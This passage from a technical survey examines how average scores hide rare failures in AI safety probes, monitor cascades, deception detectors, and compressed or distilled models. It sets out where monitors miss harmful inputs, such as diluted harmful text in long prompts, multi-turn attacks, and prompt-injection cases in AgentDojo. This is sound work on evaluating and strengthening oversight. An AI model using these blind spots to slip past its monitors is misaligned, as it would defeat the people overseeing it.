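The last column averages the error rates on all nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but a probe that missed nearly every long harmful prompt still scored 6.2%. The attention probe missed seven in eight of those prompts and still came within a percentage point of the best probe in the table.

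The method in the last row computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. A short harmful passage can fill a whole window, which a single stray token usually can't do. Kramár and colleagues also cut the attention probe's misses to 1.3% by training it on long prompts, but this took 22 times the training resources.

Averaging can work better than max pooling. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, mean and attention pooling were among the best methods overall, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. Max pooling came close to them on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to identify the stakes.

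### Which inputs do probes miss?

Nearly every study that reports results by subset finds some that are much worse than the aggregate. Robustness researchers would report the result for the worst subset, often as worst-group accuracy, alongside the average. On posts about mental health, McKenzie's attention probe did worse than every language-model monitor, even those with only a billion parameters, and the team doesn't know why. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate was low on every test set except the one made up of medical transcripts. Individual words also skewed the probe's scores. A question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors triggered a false alarm, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious.

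The best probe in the Gemini table missed 8.6% of short harmful prompts but 26% of conversations where the harmful aim emerged only over several turns.

The Beam probe did worst on conversations from real use. At the 1% setting, it caught 80.2% of harmful conversations overall, but only 72.7% of those from deployment data, compared with 92.1% of those from a synthetic campaign. Its rates on conversations from two suppliers fell between those two figures or higher. More than half of the training conversations came from deployment data, so a lack of such examples doesn't explain the gap. At the looser 5% setting, the gap was smaller, with the probe catching 97.8% of the synthetic conversations and 92.5% of those from deployment.

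An overall detection rate also leaves out when the alarm came. At the 5% setting, the Beam probe flagged 94.1% of harmful conversations at some point. In 795 of the 2,828, or 28%, the first alarm came after the first harmful part had passed. An alarm that late may be early enough for a next-day review but not for stopping the model before it acts.

Deception probes vary even more between subsets. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained simple linear classifiers to detect deception, and McKenzie's team cites the results as evidence that probes can do so reliably across diverse datasets. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 probes and found no universal deception detector. On one dataset, about facts that the model knows, AUROC was only 0.374, so honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than deceptive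 ones. A probe matched to the type of deception raised it to 0.697. In *AgentDecept*, the probe for false claims did better than a detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers. At the 5% setting, the narrower probe caught all the deceptive records, while the broader detector caught 74.4%, despite an AUROC of 0.943.

Testing on data from a new source is a more direct check. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) trained safety probes on six of seven benchmarks and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each benchmark and for nine language models. AUROC was 0.889 for two types of probe that read several layers and 0.842 for the best single-layer probe. One of the multi-layer types had done worse than the single-layer probe on familiar data, so comparing them there would have favoured the probe that did worse on new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found worse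 results for probes that estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. They did well on familiar data, but on new data almost none beat a simple baseline that needs no training.

### Thresholds that don't transfer

AUROC also leaves out how high the scores are, because it depends only on their order. If every score on a new dataset is higher by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold will flag many more harmless inputs.

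*Telling FIBS* (2026) set its probes' thresholds to flag 5% of known honest answers, then tested the probes on models asked whether they would have given the same answer without an answer key. On the larger models, one probe caught 53% to 97% of lies and flagged at most 7% of honest answers. On two smaller models, that probe and a second one flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers.

Repeated chances to raise an alarm cause a further mismatch between test and use. If a harmless task contains n independent chances, each with a false-positive rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

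1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an error has a 5% chance of occurring on each of ten independent tries, the chance of at least one error is 40%. In *AgentDecept*, the 1% false-alarm rate is per turn, and a record can contain up to 60 turns. If turns were independent, 45% of harmless 60-turn records would set off at least one alarm. The real figure is probably lower because turns in the same record resemble one another.

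Both problems appear in an experiment by Gao on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions in their tools' output. Gao ran each test case up to ten times and used a probe to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions. The probe's AUROC across single attempts was 0.922. Gao then set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, where a case counted if the probe flagged any of its harmless attempts. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe.

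Two other monitors, which had AUROCs of about 0.80 when scored by case, did slightly better at this threshold. The first caught two cases and the second caught one, all in the same simulated workplace out of four. At thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms, their false alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. The test is small and covers one seven-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about probes in general. But it shows that a probe can have an AUROC above 0.9 for single attempts and still be useless as an alarm for whole tasks.

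### Does a second check solve the problem?

The usual reply to these results is that a probe doesn't have to work alone. It needs almost no extra compute because it reuses activations that the model has already computed, so it can screen everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger monitor that uses more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a small language model does the screening and passes on about 10% of traffic, and a probe can do the same job.

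This greatly reduces false alarms. If a probe passes on 100,000 of the million conversations and the second monitor wrongly confirms 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 100 false alarms remain, compared with 10,000 before. The probe can also use a much lower threshold, so its recall at a 10% false-positive rate matters more than its recall at 0.1%. McKenzie's team suggests that even false-positive rates of 20% to 40% could be acceptable for a first filter.

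The share of harmful inputs that the system misses depends on how it combines the two checks. Let a be the share that the probe misses, b the share that the second monitor would miss if it checked them all, and c the share that both miss. The system misses a + b − c if it acts only when both raise an alarm, and c if either alarm is enough.

| Two checks that each miss 10% | Both alarms needed | Either alarm enough |
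|---|---|---|
| They never miss the same input | 20% | 0% |
| Their misses are independent | 19% | 1% |
| They miss exactly the same inputs | 10% | 10% |

A screening system flags an input only when both the probe and the second monitor flag it, so it misses at least as much as the probe does at its screening threshold. A system that flags an input when either one does can miss much less, but only if the two tend to fail on different inputs. It also has to run the second monitor on every input, which gives up the savings from screening.

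Kramár's team tested a compromise in which the system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sends the other inputs to a Gemini model. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs gave a lower test error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. Gemini can correct the probe's misses only when the score is neither very high nor very low. If a harmful passage is so diluted that the probe scores the input as clearly harmless, the input isn't sent to Gemini.

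Some evidence suggests that probes and language models make different mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe's scores were less correlated with a separate language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone. McKenzie's team also found that adding a language model could help even when it was weaker than the probe. But two monitors whose scores are weakly correlated overall can still both fail on one kind of input.

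A probe's average scores probably hide failures on long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) found that language models used as safety filters pay less attention to an unsafe passage as the harmless text around it grows. When the researchers repeated the passage to keep up with the length, attention to it did not fall, so the cause was dilution by harmless text rather than length itself. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that Llama-3 picked out a smaller share of harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones increased.

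On the long harmful prompts, the attention probe missed 87.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model, missed 55.4%. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, at least 43% of the prompts must have got past both. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6.1%. If it checked every prompt and a flag from either one counted, the pair would miss at most 6.1%, but if it checked only the prompts that the attention probe flagged at the tested threshold, the pair would miss at least 87.9%.

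## What have distillation, compression and robustness studies found behind good averages?

Engineers often replace a large network with one that needs less memory or computation. They train a small network to copy the large one (distillation), delete some of the large network's weights (pruning), or store the weights with fewer bits (quantisation). They have compared these replacements with the full model on far more networks and inputs than interpretability researchers have. Robustness researchers study a related problem, classifiers that do well on average but badly on some kinds of input, and have developed scores and training methods that count bad cases more heavily.

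### Students that disagree with their teachers

In distillation, researchers train a student network to match the probabilities that a teacher network gives to each possible answer. They usually judge the student by its accuracy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) instead measured how often the student and teacher choose the same answer.

On handwritten digits, a student with enough training examples agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the best student of a five-network ensemble agreed with it on only 86%. In another experiment, the student had the same architecture as its teacher and so could have copied it perfectly, but the two agreed on only 77% of test images, with a mean KL divergence of 0.84 nats.

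Even these figures may overstate how much the student copied, because two unrelated networks that are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90%. Stanton's team therefore also tested students trained to copy a different teacher. These often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did, so much of the agreement came from the networks being good at the same task. High agreement between a circuit and the full model can arise in the same way, as with the IOI circuit that matched almost all of GPT-2's correct answers but few of its errors.

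A student can match its teacher on the training data and still differ elsewhere, because many different networks give the same answers on any finite set of images. With ordinary training images, students matched their ensemble teacher almost perfectly on the training set but on only about 85% of test images. More varied images should rule out more of the networks that differ from the teacher, but they also made the teacher harder to copy. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the images reduced agreement on the training set itself to 60% for a student with its teacher's architecture, though test agreement was still better than with some of the milder alterations.

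Longer training helped little. In a smaller experiment, going from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised training agreement only from 79% to 83%. The student reached nearly 100% when it started 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's own weights, but not when it started 25% of the way. This shows that training had failed to find a perfect copy that existed. A transcoder's poor match may likewise reflect a failure of training, so it is weak evidence that no simple description of the layer exists.

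Agreement and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Stanton's team trained a student with the same architecture as its teacher, and when they gave it more images to learn from, it agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement always fell short of 100%, but students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which studied language models, found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance. How well a student matches its teacher therefore has to be measured separately from its accuracy.

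### Pruning damages some classes more than others

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the inputs that compression harms. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them with unpruned networks. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, and an image as affected if pruning changed the label that most of the networks gave it.

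| Compression | Accuracy | Affected classes (of 1,000) | Affected test images (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Pruning half of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, but it shifted the accuracy of 170 classes relative to the average. Some of these classes gained, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

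The smaller counts are weak evidence of damage. The significance test has a 5% false-positive rate, so among 1,000 classes it would flag about 50 by chance, close to the 58 flagged for 16-bit storage. The 2,019 images flagged for 16-bit storage are probably mostly ones where the top labels nearly tie, so the most common label among 30 networks changes easily. Chance and near-ties are less likely to explain the increases at 50% and 90% pruning.

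The affected images were difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly. Hooker's team asked 85 people to examine a sample. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others, and found that 44% of the affected images required distinguishing between very similar classes, again compared with 9% of the others. Some of the changed answers are therefore no worse than the originals, but they still count as mismatches if the stand-in is meant to reproduce what the full model does.

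### Accuracy stays the same while answers change

Dutta's team at Microsoft found a similar effect in language models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six quantisation methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped, meaning that they changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If G answers out of N improve and L get worse, then

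change in accuracy = (G − L) / N

flip rate = (G + L) / N.

This is the cancellation of signed errors described earlier. It is not obvious why gains and losses should be nearly equal, because a right answer can change to any of several wrong options, while a wrong answer can become right only by changing to the one right option. Dutta's team attributed the balance to the model's margin, the gap in probability between its top two choices. Margins are smaller on questions the model gets wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change those answers.

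For example, one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of the full model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones on MMLU, a set of exam questions. If the full model gets 60% of questions right and half of the changed wrong answers become right, 3.0% of all answers go from right to wrong and 2.6% go from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by 0.4 points, while 5.6% of answers switch between right and wrong.

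Perplexity, another common score for language models, has the same weakness. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so random noise that raises some log-probabilities and lowers others by the same total amount leaves it unchanged.

In a more recent study, *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) found that quantising the 7-billion-parameter Teuken model to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on 1,838 questions about everyday physics from 68.9% to 68.7%, yet 4.84% of its answers flipped. The total variation distance was 0.56, so more than half of the probability had moved. This distance covers only the token right after the prompt, whereas accuracy depends on the probabilities of the complete answer options, so the large shift may involve wording that has little effect on the answer.

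### What quantisation tools report

Some software already prints more than an average. The documentation page llama.cpp's *Perplexity* describes the tests that come with a popular open-source program for running quantised models. As well as the mean KL divergence, the program prints the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles and the maximum. It also prints the change in the probability of the correct next token. These are the results for three versions of Llama 3 8B, in percentage points except for the last row:

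| Change in the correct token's probability | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Median | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 1st percentile | −3.7 | −6.8 | −19.6 |
| 0.1st percentile | −6.6 | −16.6 | −56.1 |
| Minimum | −24.3 | −68.5 | −98.7 |
| Same most likely token | 97.7% | 96.0% | 91.9% |

The 6-bit version's mean change is barely distinguishable from zero, but it lost 68.5 points on one token. The 4-bit version lost at least 56.1 points on one token in 1,000 and gained at least 27.1 points on one token in 1,000. Random noise would produce gains and losses of similar size, so the difference is a sign of real damage in the tail. The program calculates its error bar for the mean KL divergence as if the errors on individual tokens followed a normal distribution.

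*Task-Phase-Conditioned Expert Routing Is Not a Reliable Proxy for Quantization Sensitivity* (Liu, 2026) shows how far they can be from normal. Liu compressed most of the weights of Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to about 2.7 bits each, then measured the KL divergence on about 331,000 tokens of code, with an 8-bit version standing in for the full model. The last column below is calculated for comparison.

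| Error in nats | Measured | Exponential distribution with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0016 | 0.024 |
| Mean | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 95th percentile | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| 99th percentile | 0.437 | 0.158 |
| Maximum | 26.4 | about 0.45 |

If the errors were exponentially distributed, the largest in the whole test would be about 0.45 nats. In Liu's data, almost 1% of tokens had an error that large. The largest actual error is about 770 times the mean. An error of that size would occur if the 8-bit version were certain of a token and the compressed version gave that token a probability of about one in 290 billion. The worst 5% of tokens account for at least a quarter of the total error. These errors look much more heavy-tailed than those of the IOI circuit on matched prompts, which were nearly exponential.

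Liu also gave some layers more bits and others fewer, keeping the total size unchanged. The mean error rose from 0.034 to about 0.038, and the 99th percentile rose from 0.437 to between 0.483 and 0.495. More tokens had fairly large errors, but the median hardly moved and the maximum stayed between 26.4 and 27.5, so checking only those two would have missed the change.

The choice of test text mattered too. A 4-bit version had a mean error of 0.0193 on a 12,000-token sample but 0.0147 on the full set, and the ranking of the versions changed.

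Some reported errors are so small that they are mostly rounding. KL divergence cannot be negative, but llama.cpp's documentation lists negative values on more than 10% of tokens in a comparison of two 16-bit formats. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested PyTorch's standard KL function on two 8-bit copies of a small language model. With 16-bit arithmetic, the function understated the mean by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and gave negative values on 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. Rounding this small doesn't matter for an error of 26 nats, but it can change the ranking of two very close copies.

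### When a few tokens carry most of the divergence

*TempQuant* (2026) split tokens by whether quantisation had changed the model's top prediction. The changed tokens were a small share of the total but accounted for most of the error on every divergence measure in the study. The study then tried to correct the quantised model by adjusting how sharply its probabilities were concentrated. A single adjustment fitted only to the unchanged tokens slightly improved their match with the original model but increased the overall error.

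The same mean KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different numbers of changed answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. A small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows with ε². The chance of a changed answer on a token is thus roughly proportional to the square root of its KL divergence. Averaging the KL divergence before taking the root gives a different result from averaging the roots, and Felicio measures the difference with the ratio

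J = average of √(KL on each token) / √(average KL).

If a share p of tokens have equal errors and the rest have none, J is √p, so J² can be read as the effective share of tokens with errors. J was typically 0.75 on ordinary text and 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The errors were therefore about as concentrated as if they had been spread equally over 56% of tokens on ordinary text and 14% on GSM8K.

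Felicio then compared pairs of compressed models whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the two came from different models and test texts, the one with the lower mean KL divergence had more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs. Mean total variation distance gave the wrong order in 1.3%. For copies of one model tested on the same text, mean KL divergence gave the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs. Mean KL divergence therefore works well for comparing stand-ins for one model on one task, but is less reliable for comparing figures from different papers.

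Total variation also limits how much the prediction can change at each position. If the distance is d, the full model's most likely token can lose at most d in probability, and any other token can gain at most d. The most likely token therefore cannot change unless d is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. If those are 70% and 20%, d must be at least 0.25. The average distance gives no such guarantee for a particular position.

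### Does the tail predict quality?

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that a tail quantile was hardly better than the mean at identifying the better of two good quantised models with similar means. The study covered 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model from Mistral. Across all the Qwen versions, the rank correlation between mean KL divergence and benchmark score was −0.72, so versions closer to the full model tended to score higher. Among the 17 versions closest to the full model, the correlation was zero for the mean and −0.11 for the 99th percentile. The results for Devstral were similar.

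The comparison among good versions provides only weak evidence that there is no relationship. It covers just 16 or 17 versions of each model, and any correlation tends to shrink when the range of values is narrow. The team also set the group's cutoff at the point where the correlation stopped being significant, though the result held when they instead used versions that kept at least 99% of the full model's score. By contrast, *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL divergence even among nearly perfect copies.

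Nikolić's team convincingly explains their result. KL divergence correlated with the number of answers that flipped (0.94 for the 17 Qwen versions), but not with whether they got better or worse. In an extreme example from Felicio, two pruning methods left Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence on mathematics problems and almost the same rate of changed tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while the other raised it by 4.8.

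That limitation is serious for someone choosing a model to use, but it matters much less for an explanation, because a stand-in that is right where the full model is wrong has still failed to match it.

### Known and hidden subgroups

Robustness researchers often divide a test set into groups and report the accuracy on the worst one. A classifier with 97% accuracy on a group that makes up 95% of the data and 60% accuracy on the rest has an average accuracy of 95.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 60%. Worst-group accuracy is still an average within that group, so it can be high even if the classifier fails on a small part of the group.

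A model can also be trained for this score. Let L(g) be the average loss in group g and w(g) the group's share of the data. Ordinary training minimises

Σ w(g) · L(g),

whereas group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest L(g), however small that group is. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this change alone failed for large networks. These can fit every training example, which makes the loss close to zero in every group, so the new objective has nothing left to improve. The bad group shows up only on new data. Adding strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training data so closely, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

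The IOI circuit search that gave GPT-2's errors half of the total weight is a milder version of the same idea. The trade-off was that agreement on GPT-2's correct answers fell.

Both approaches require someone to know the groups in advance. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examined groups that the labels do not record. For instance, a single label for lung cancer covers both solid and partly solid tumours, which look different on a scan. Performance on clinically important subgroups differed by up to 20%. The study found such groups by adding more detailed labels, having people inspect the errors and using an algorithm to look for clusters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still describes finding such groups as the missing step, because methods such as group DRO assume that the groups are known or can be approximated.

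Circuit researchers have the same difficulty. Nobody would have thought to report the IOI circuit's errors on romantic objects separately before seeing a list of the prompts it handled worst. A group found this way needs to be tested on new prompts, because some pattern will appear in almost any short list of failures.

### Between the mean and the worst case

When no groups are available, one can give large errors more weight directly. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale for how a classifier responds to small changes in its input. Applied to the error e(x) of a stand-in, the formula is

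M(q) = (average of e(x)^q)^(1/q).

With q = 1 this is the mean, and as q grows it approaches the largest error. The tail mean offers another scale, from the mean over all inputs to the average over an ever smaller worst fraction. For the earlier stand-in with an error of 20 nats on one input in 10,000 and 0.01 nats on the others, the two scales give:

| q | M(q), in nats | Worst fraction | Tail mean, in nats |
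|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 100% | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| Infinity | 20 | 0.01% | 20 |

A failure of size s that affects a share p of inputs contributes about s × p^(1/q), so raising q makes its rarity count for less. Higher values of q also give a stronger version of Markov's inequality:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ (M(q) / t)^q.

In this example, the mean implies that at most 0.06% of inputs have errors of 20 nats or more, and using q = 2 lowers that limit to 0.01%, the true figure. However, M(q) can be infinite even when the mean is finite. For the Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, M(q) is infinite for every q of 1.5 or more, and an estimate from a sample would tend to keep rising as the sample grew.

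In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) train classifiers to withstand most small changes to an input rather than all of them. For each input, they replace the largest loss over these changes with a tail quantile of the losses, so a chosen small share of changes may still cause errors. Because quantiles are hard to optimise, the algorithm uses the tail mean instead.

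Training against the worst case often makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs. In the theoretical settings that Robey's team studied, allowing a few exceptions removed this trade-off. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, also reports that worst-case training can require arbitrarily many more examples than ordinary training, while the relaxed method requires no more. In experiments on three small-image datasets, the relaxed method also needed considerably less computing power.

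The relaxation is suitable when changes arise by chance. An attacker looks for the exceptions, so defending against one requires knowing the true worst case or a bound on it. Formal verification is an attempt to prove one of these.

### What carries over to explanations

A student or a quantised model performs the task itself, so each mistake does harm on the input where it occurs. If the mistakes are about equally harmful, only their frequency matters, and an average is a reasonable summary. An explanation is instead used to judge another model, for example to conclude that it has no hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. If the explanation leaves out the trigger, that conclusion is wrong for every later use of the model, even if the trigger appears in only one test input in a million. An explanation can also be wrong on many inputs without harm if those inputs are irrelevant to the judgement.

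A probe that raises alarms is more like a distilled student model, because each attack it misses does direct harm. So the results on worst groups and hidden subgroups apply to such probes with little change.

The measured tails are harder to generalize. The IOI circuit's mean error on matched prompts was about 17 times that of Liu's compressed model, but its largest error in a million pairs was 8.8 nats, a third of Liu's maximum. Part of the difference may come from the test data, since mixing easy and hard tokens can by itself produce a long tail. The IOI prompts follow a few templates, while Liu's test covered code in 21 programming languages.

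Felicio's conversion from total variation to changed answers may not hold for circuits either. It worked because most compression methods disturb the model's logits much as random noise would, and Felicio warns against assuming that other kinds of change do the same. A circuit leaves out particular components, so its errors are more likely to be concentrated on particular wrong answers, as when the docstring circuit repeatedly predicted "file".

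It is easier to check an explanation for mismatches on individual inputs than a compressed model. People use a compressed model to avoid running the full one, so they cannot easily compare the two on each new input. An explained model is already running, so researchers can compare its outputs with the stand-in's. Researchers who report a mean KL divergence for a circuit have already computed the error on every prompt, so they could report the same percentiles as llama.cpp with almost no extra work.

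## How well can rare, large errors be estimated from a limited sample?

The percentiles that programs like llama.cpp print describe the inputs in one test set. Anyone who relies on a stand-in also needs to know how large its errors may be on other inputs, which may be far more numerous. Counting the errors in the sample gives some limits on this, whatever the shape of the tail. More precise estimates require extrapolation, which can be badly wrong if the tail changes shape beyond the sample or if the sample lacks a whole kind of failure.

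### What a clean test proves

Suppose a stand-in fails on a share q of inputs, where failing means having an error above some threshold. The chance that n independent test inputs include no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. With 1,000 tests and no failures, the bound is 0.3%. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 requires 30,000 tests without a failure, and a claim of at most one in a million requires three million. At 99% confidence, the bound with no failures is 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% bound rises to 4.7/n.

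Even three million clean tests leave room for about ten failures in ten million queries.

### Bounding a percentile

A related result bounds the size of errors instead of their frequency. To check how far their circuits' measured percentiles could be trusted, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved a theorem about sorted samples. Let x be the true value of a percentile, and p the share of inputs with errors below it, so p is 0.99 for the 99th percentile. Draw n independent inputs, sort their errors from smallest to largest, and choose a small margin ε. Take the error in position k, where k is (p + ε) × n rounded up. Then

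P(kth smallest error ≥ x) = P(B ≤ k − 1),

where B is the number of successes in n independent tries that each succeed with probability p (a binomial variable).

Each test error falls below x with probability p, and B is the number that do. The kth smallest error is below x only if at least k errors are, so it is a valid upper bound on x whenever B is at most k − 1. The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

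The two researchers calculated how many inputs this takes. The last column follows from their formula:

| Percentile | Margin ε | Confidence | Inputs needed | Error to use as the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.04 | 95% | 59 | Largest |
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 | 6th largest |
| 99th | 0.005 | 99% | 1,736 | 9th largest |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 | 16th largest |

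The first row is the 3/n rule in another form. The probability that all 59 errors fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the largest error is an upper bound on that percentile with just over 95% confidence.

By the same reasoning, the largest of 299 errors bounds the 99th percentile. The third row uses 750 more inputs to get a tighter bound. In the earlier Pareto example with an index of 1.5, the true 99th percentile is 0.215 nats. The largest of 299 errors is typically about 0.57 nats, while the sixth largest of 1,049 is about 0.32. Because the bound's margin is a share of inputs, the same margin covers more nats when the tail is heavier.

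It pays to use the exact binomial formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, would call for 59,915 inputs in the third row.

Neither result limits how large the errors beyond the chosen percentile can be. If errors have no upper limit, no sample can bound their mean or maximum without further assumptions, because a larger error could always be too rare to appear in the sample.

### A million pairs are not a million tests

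Both results require independent inputs, but the million pairs in the main circuit test reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts. Suppose one clean prompt in 1,000 makes the circuit fail whichever corrupted prompt it is paired with. A sample of 1,000 clean prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. None of the million pairs would then show a failure, and the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of three failures per million pairs when the true rate is 1,000 per million.

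Treating the pairs as 1,000 independent draws gives 93.4% confidence in the bound on the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.005. A million independently drawn pairs would give almost 100% confidence, even with a margin of 0.0005. A researcher who wants the full benefit of a large sample should therefore draw new prompts for every pair.

The same problem arises with tokens. The 331,000 tokens of code in Liu's quantisation test came from far fewer files, and one unusual file may cause failures on hundreds of tokens. When failures cluster like this, the number of files is a safer value for n than the number of tokens.

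### Extrapolating from the largest errors

When millions of tests are too expensive, one can fit a curve to the largest errors in a smaller sample and extend it. Extreme value theory supplies the curve. For most common distributions, the amounts by which errors exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(error > u + y, given error > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

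Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is like that of a Pareto distribution with an index of 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and if ξ is negative, errors have an upper limit. One chooses u, fits σ and ξ to the excesses, and multiplies the result by the share of inputs whose errors exceed u.

Small mistakes in ξ greatly change the estimated probability of errors far beyond the data. In the Pareto example, the true ξ is 0.67, and errors above 20 nats occur on one input in 90,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs with u at the 99th percentile leaves about 100 excesses, so the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.17. If σ is correct but ξ is one standard error too low, the estimated rate is one in 490,000, and if ξ is one standard error too high, it is one in 30,000.

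The choice of threshold is another source of error. If u is too low, the fit describes ordinary inputs, and if it is too high, few excesses remain to fit. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) fitted exponential tails to the severity of factual mistakes by 21 language models. When the threshold was chosen separately for each model, larger models had heavier tails (a correlation of −0.56 between size and the slope of the tail). When all models shared one low threshold, the correlation reversed to +0.79. Wang attributes the reversal to the second fit mostly measuring minor mistakes.

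### Forecasting the riskiest query

The best-known use of this idea in AI safety comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict from a few hundred queries how dangerous the worst of many thousands would be. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved, so they instead measured the probability r that each query produces a given bad output. The method then has four steps:

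1. Convert each probability to a score, s = −ln(−ln r), which stretches out the differences between very small probabilities.
2. Sort the scores and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line to them, ln P(score > s) = a·s + b. An exponential tail would give exactly such a line.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The team tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared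 with 34% for the new method.

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a poor summary. The team reports that 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Other quantities were easier to forecast. For the share of queries with a probability above a set level, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. In a smaller test of forecasts for the chance of any useful instructions, rather than one fixed sentence, the error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. No forecast extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, and the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution.

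### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Instead of extending a curve, one can make failures more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) its probability under a new distribution that favours failures, then

P(failure) = average over inputs drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if x fails, and 0 otherwise].

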